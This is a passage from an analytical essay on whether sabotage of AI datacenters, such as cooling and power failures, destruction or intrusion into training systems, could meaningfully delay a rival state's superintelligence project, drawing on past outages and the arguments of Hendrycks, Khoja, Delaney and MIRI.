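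Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that states fearing a rival's superintelligence would be tempted to attack anyway, and that agreed warnings and inspections would make a mistake less likely. This is a fair answer on escalation, but it doesn't show how much delay an attack would cause.

### Months of delay would probably take destruction

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney, counts sabotage as successful if it delays US AI development by at least six months, which is a useful threshold. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect a US superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then cause such a delay, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The product of these is about 25%.

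Ordinary outages are far shorter than six months. A single run would lose that much time only after more than 200 interruptions of 20.5 hours each, or about 90 of 48.5 hours. An operator would change its equipment or leave the site long before then. The accidents support the critics on this point, because cooling and power usually return within hours or days when the equipment survives.

Destruction could pass the threshold. The damaged AWS sites in the Gulf were still out of use more than eight months after the first strike, and an AI developer would find it harder to move than most of Amazon's customers did. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that AI projects are vulnerable, but only at the top of their escalation ladder, where the risk of war is greatest. The measures least likely to start a war seem to delay a project by days, at least when they work by interrupting power or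 cooling. The Gulf strikes also took place during a war that had already begun, so they don't show how a country would respond to a strike in peacetime.

Short delays might still matter in a very close race. MIRI considers it plausible that an intelligence recursion could move too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. If the decisive stage lasted ten days, a two-day outage would lengthen it by a fifth. But a rival would have to know that the stage had begun, which is harder when events move that fast.

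Sabotage could also make developers distrust their own model, which no accident in this record did. If investigators found that an intruder had been in the training system for 20 days, a cautious developer might return to a checkpoint from before the break-in and lose 22% of a 90-day run. Delaney suggests that even a claim to have tampered with a model might keep a government from using it for military purposes. The cooling and power failures give no basis for estimating delays caused by this distrust.

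Accidents also make signals between states harder to read. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it. But they also want early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and a rival that blames a faulty chiller will miss the warning. Mistaking an accident for an attack is more dangerous. If a country has 50 large AI sites and each loses cooling by accident once a year on average, the chance that at least one fails during a two-week crisis is about 85%. CoreWeave's site failed four times in five weeks, and nobody has reported an attack there. During a confrontation over AI, a government might be less willing to believe that a tripped utility feed caused a failure.

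### Less warning in liquid-cooled halls

Most of the detailed outage reports describe air-cooled, general-purpose halls. In London in 2022 and in the Netherlands, Google's engineers had hours to decide on a shutdown. They would probably have much less time in a dense, liquid-cooled AI hall.

Coolant heats much faster if the pumps stop, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a rack releases 100 kilowatts into its coolant, and its share of the loop holds 200 liters of water, which absorbs about 840 kilojoules for each degree it warms. If the pumps keep running but nothing removes the heat, the water warms by about 7°C a minute. If the pumps stop too, the heat goes mainly into the small amount of water next to the chips. Ten liters would warm by 2.4°C a second, or 20°C in about eight seconds, though the metal around the chips would slow this slightly. Nobody could decide on a shutdown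 in that time, so the chips would have to slow down or switch off automatically.

A training run that stops suddenly loses only the work since its last checkpoint. The stop might do more harm to the hardware. CoreWeave's October notices show that some racks can still need servicing after a cooling failure, even once power and cooling are back. The notices don't show whether any chips broke, and they are too vague to show how fast the halls heated.

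The times for restoring the cooling plant should apply to training clusters better than the warning times do, because liquid-cooled halls often depend on the same kinds of chillers, pumps, valves and controllers. Restarting the computers could be faster or slower. A training cluster doesn't have Sydney's 250,000 customer databases to repair, and its owner can restart one job from one checkpoint. But technicians may first have to check the coolant in every affected rack, which is rarely necessary in an air-cooled hall. CoreWeave's outage of 20 November lasted almost as long as Google's in London in 2022, but that may be a coincidence, since so little has been published about what CoreWeave had to repair.
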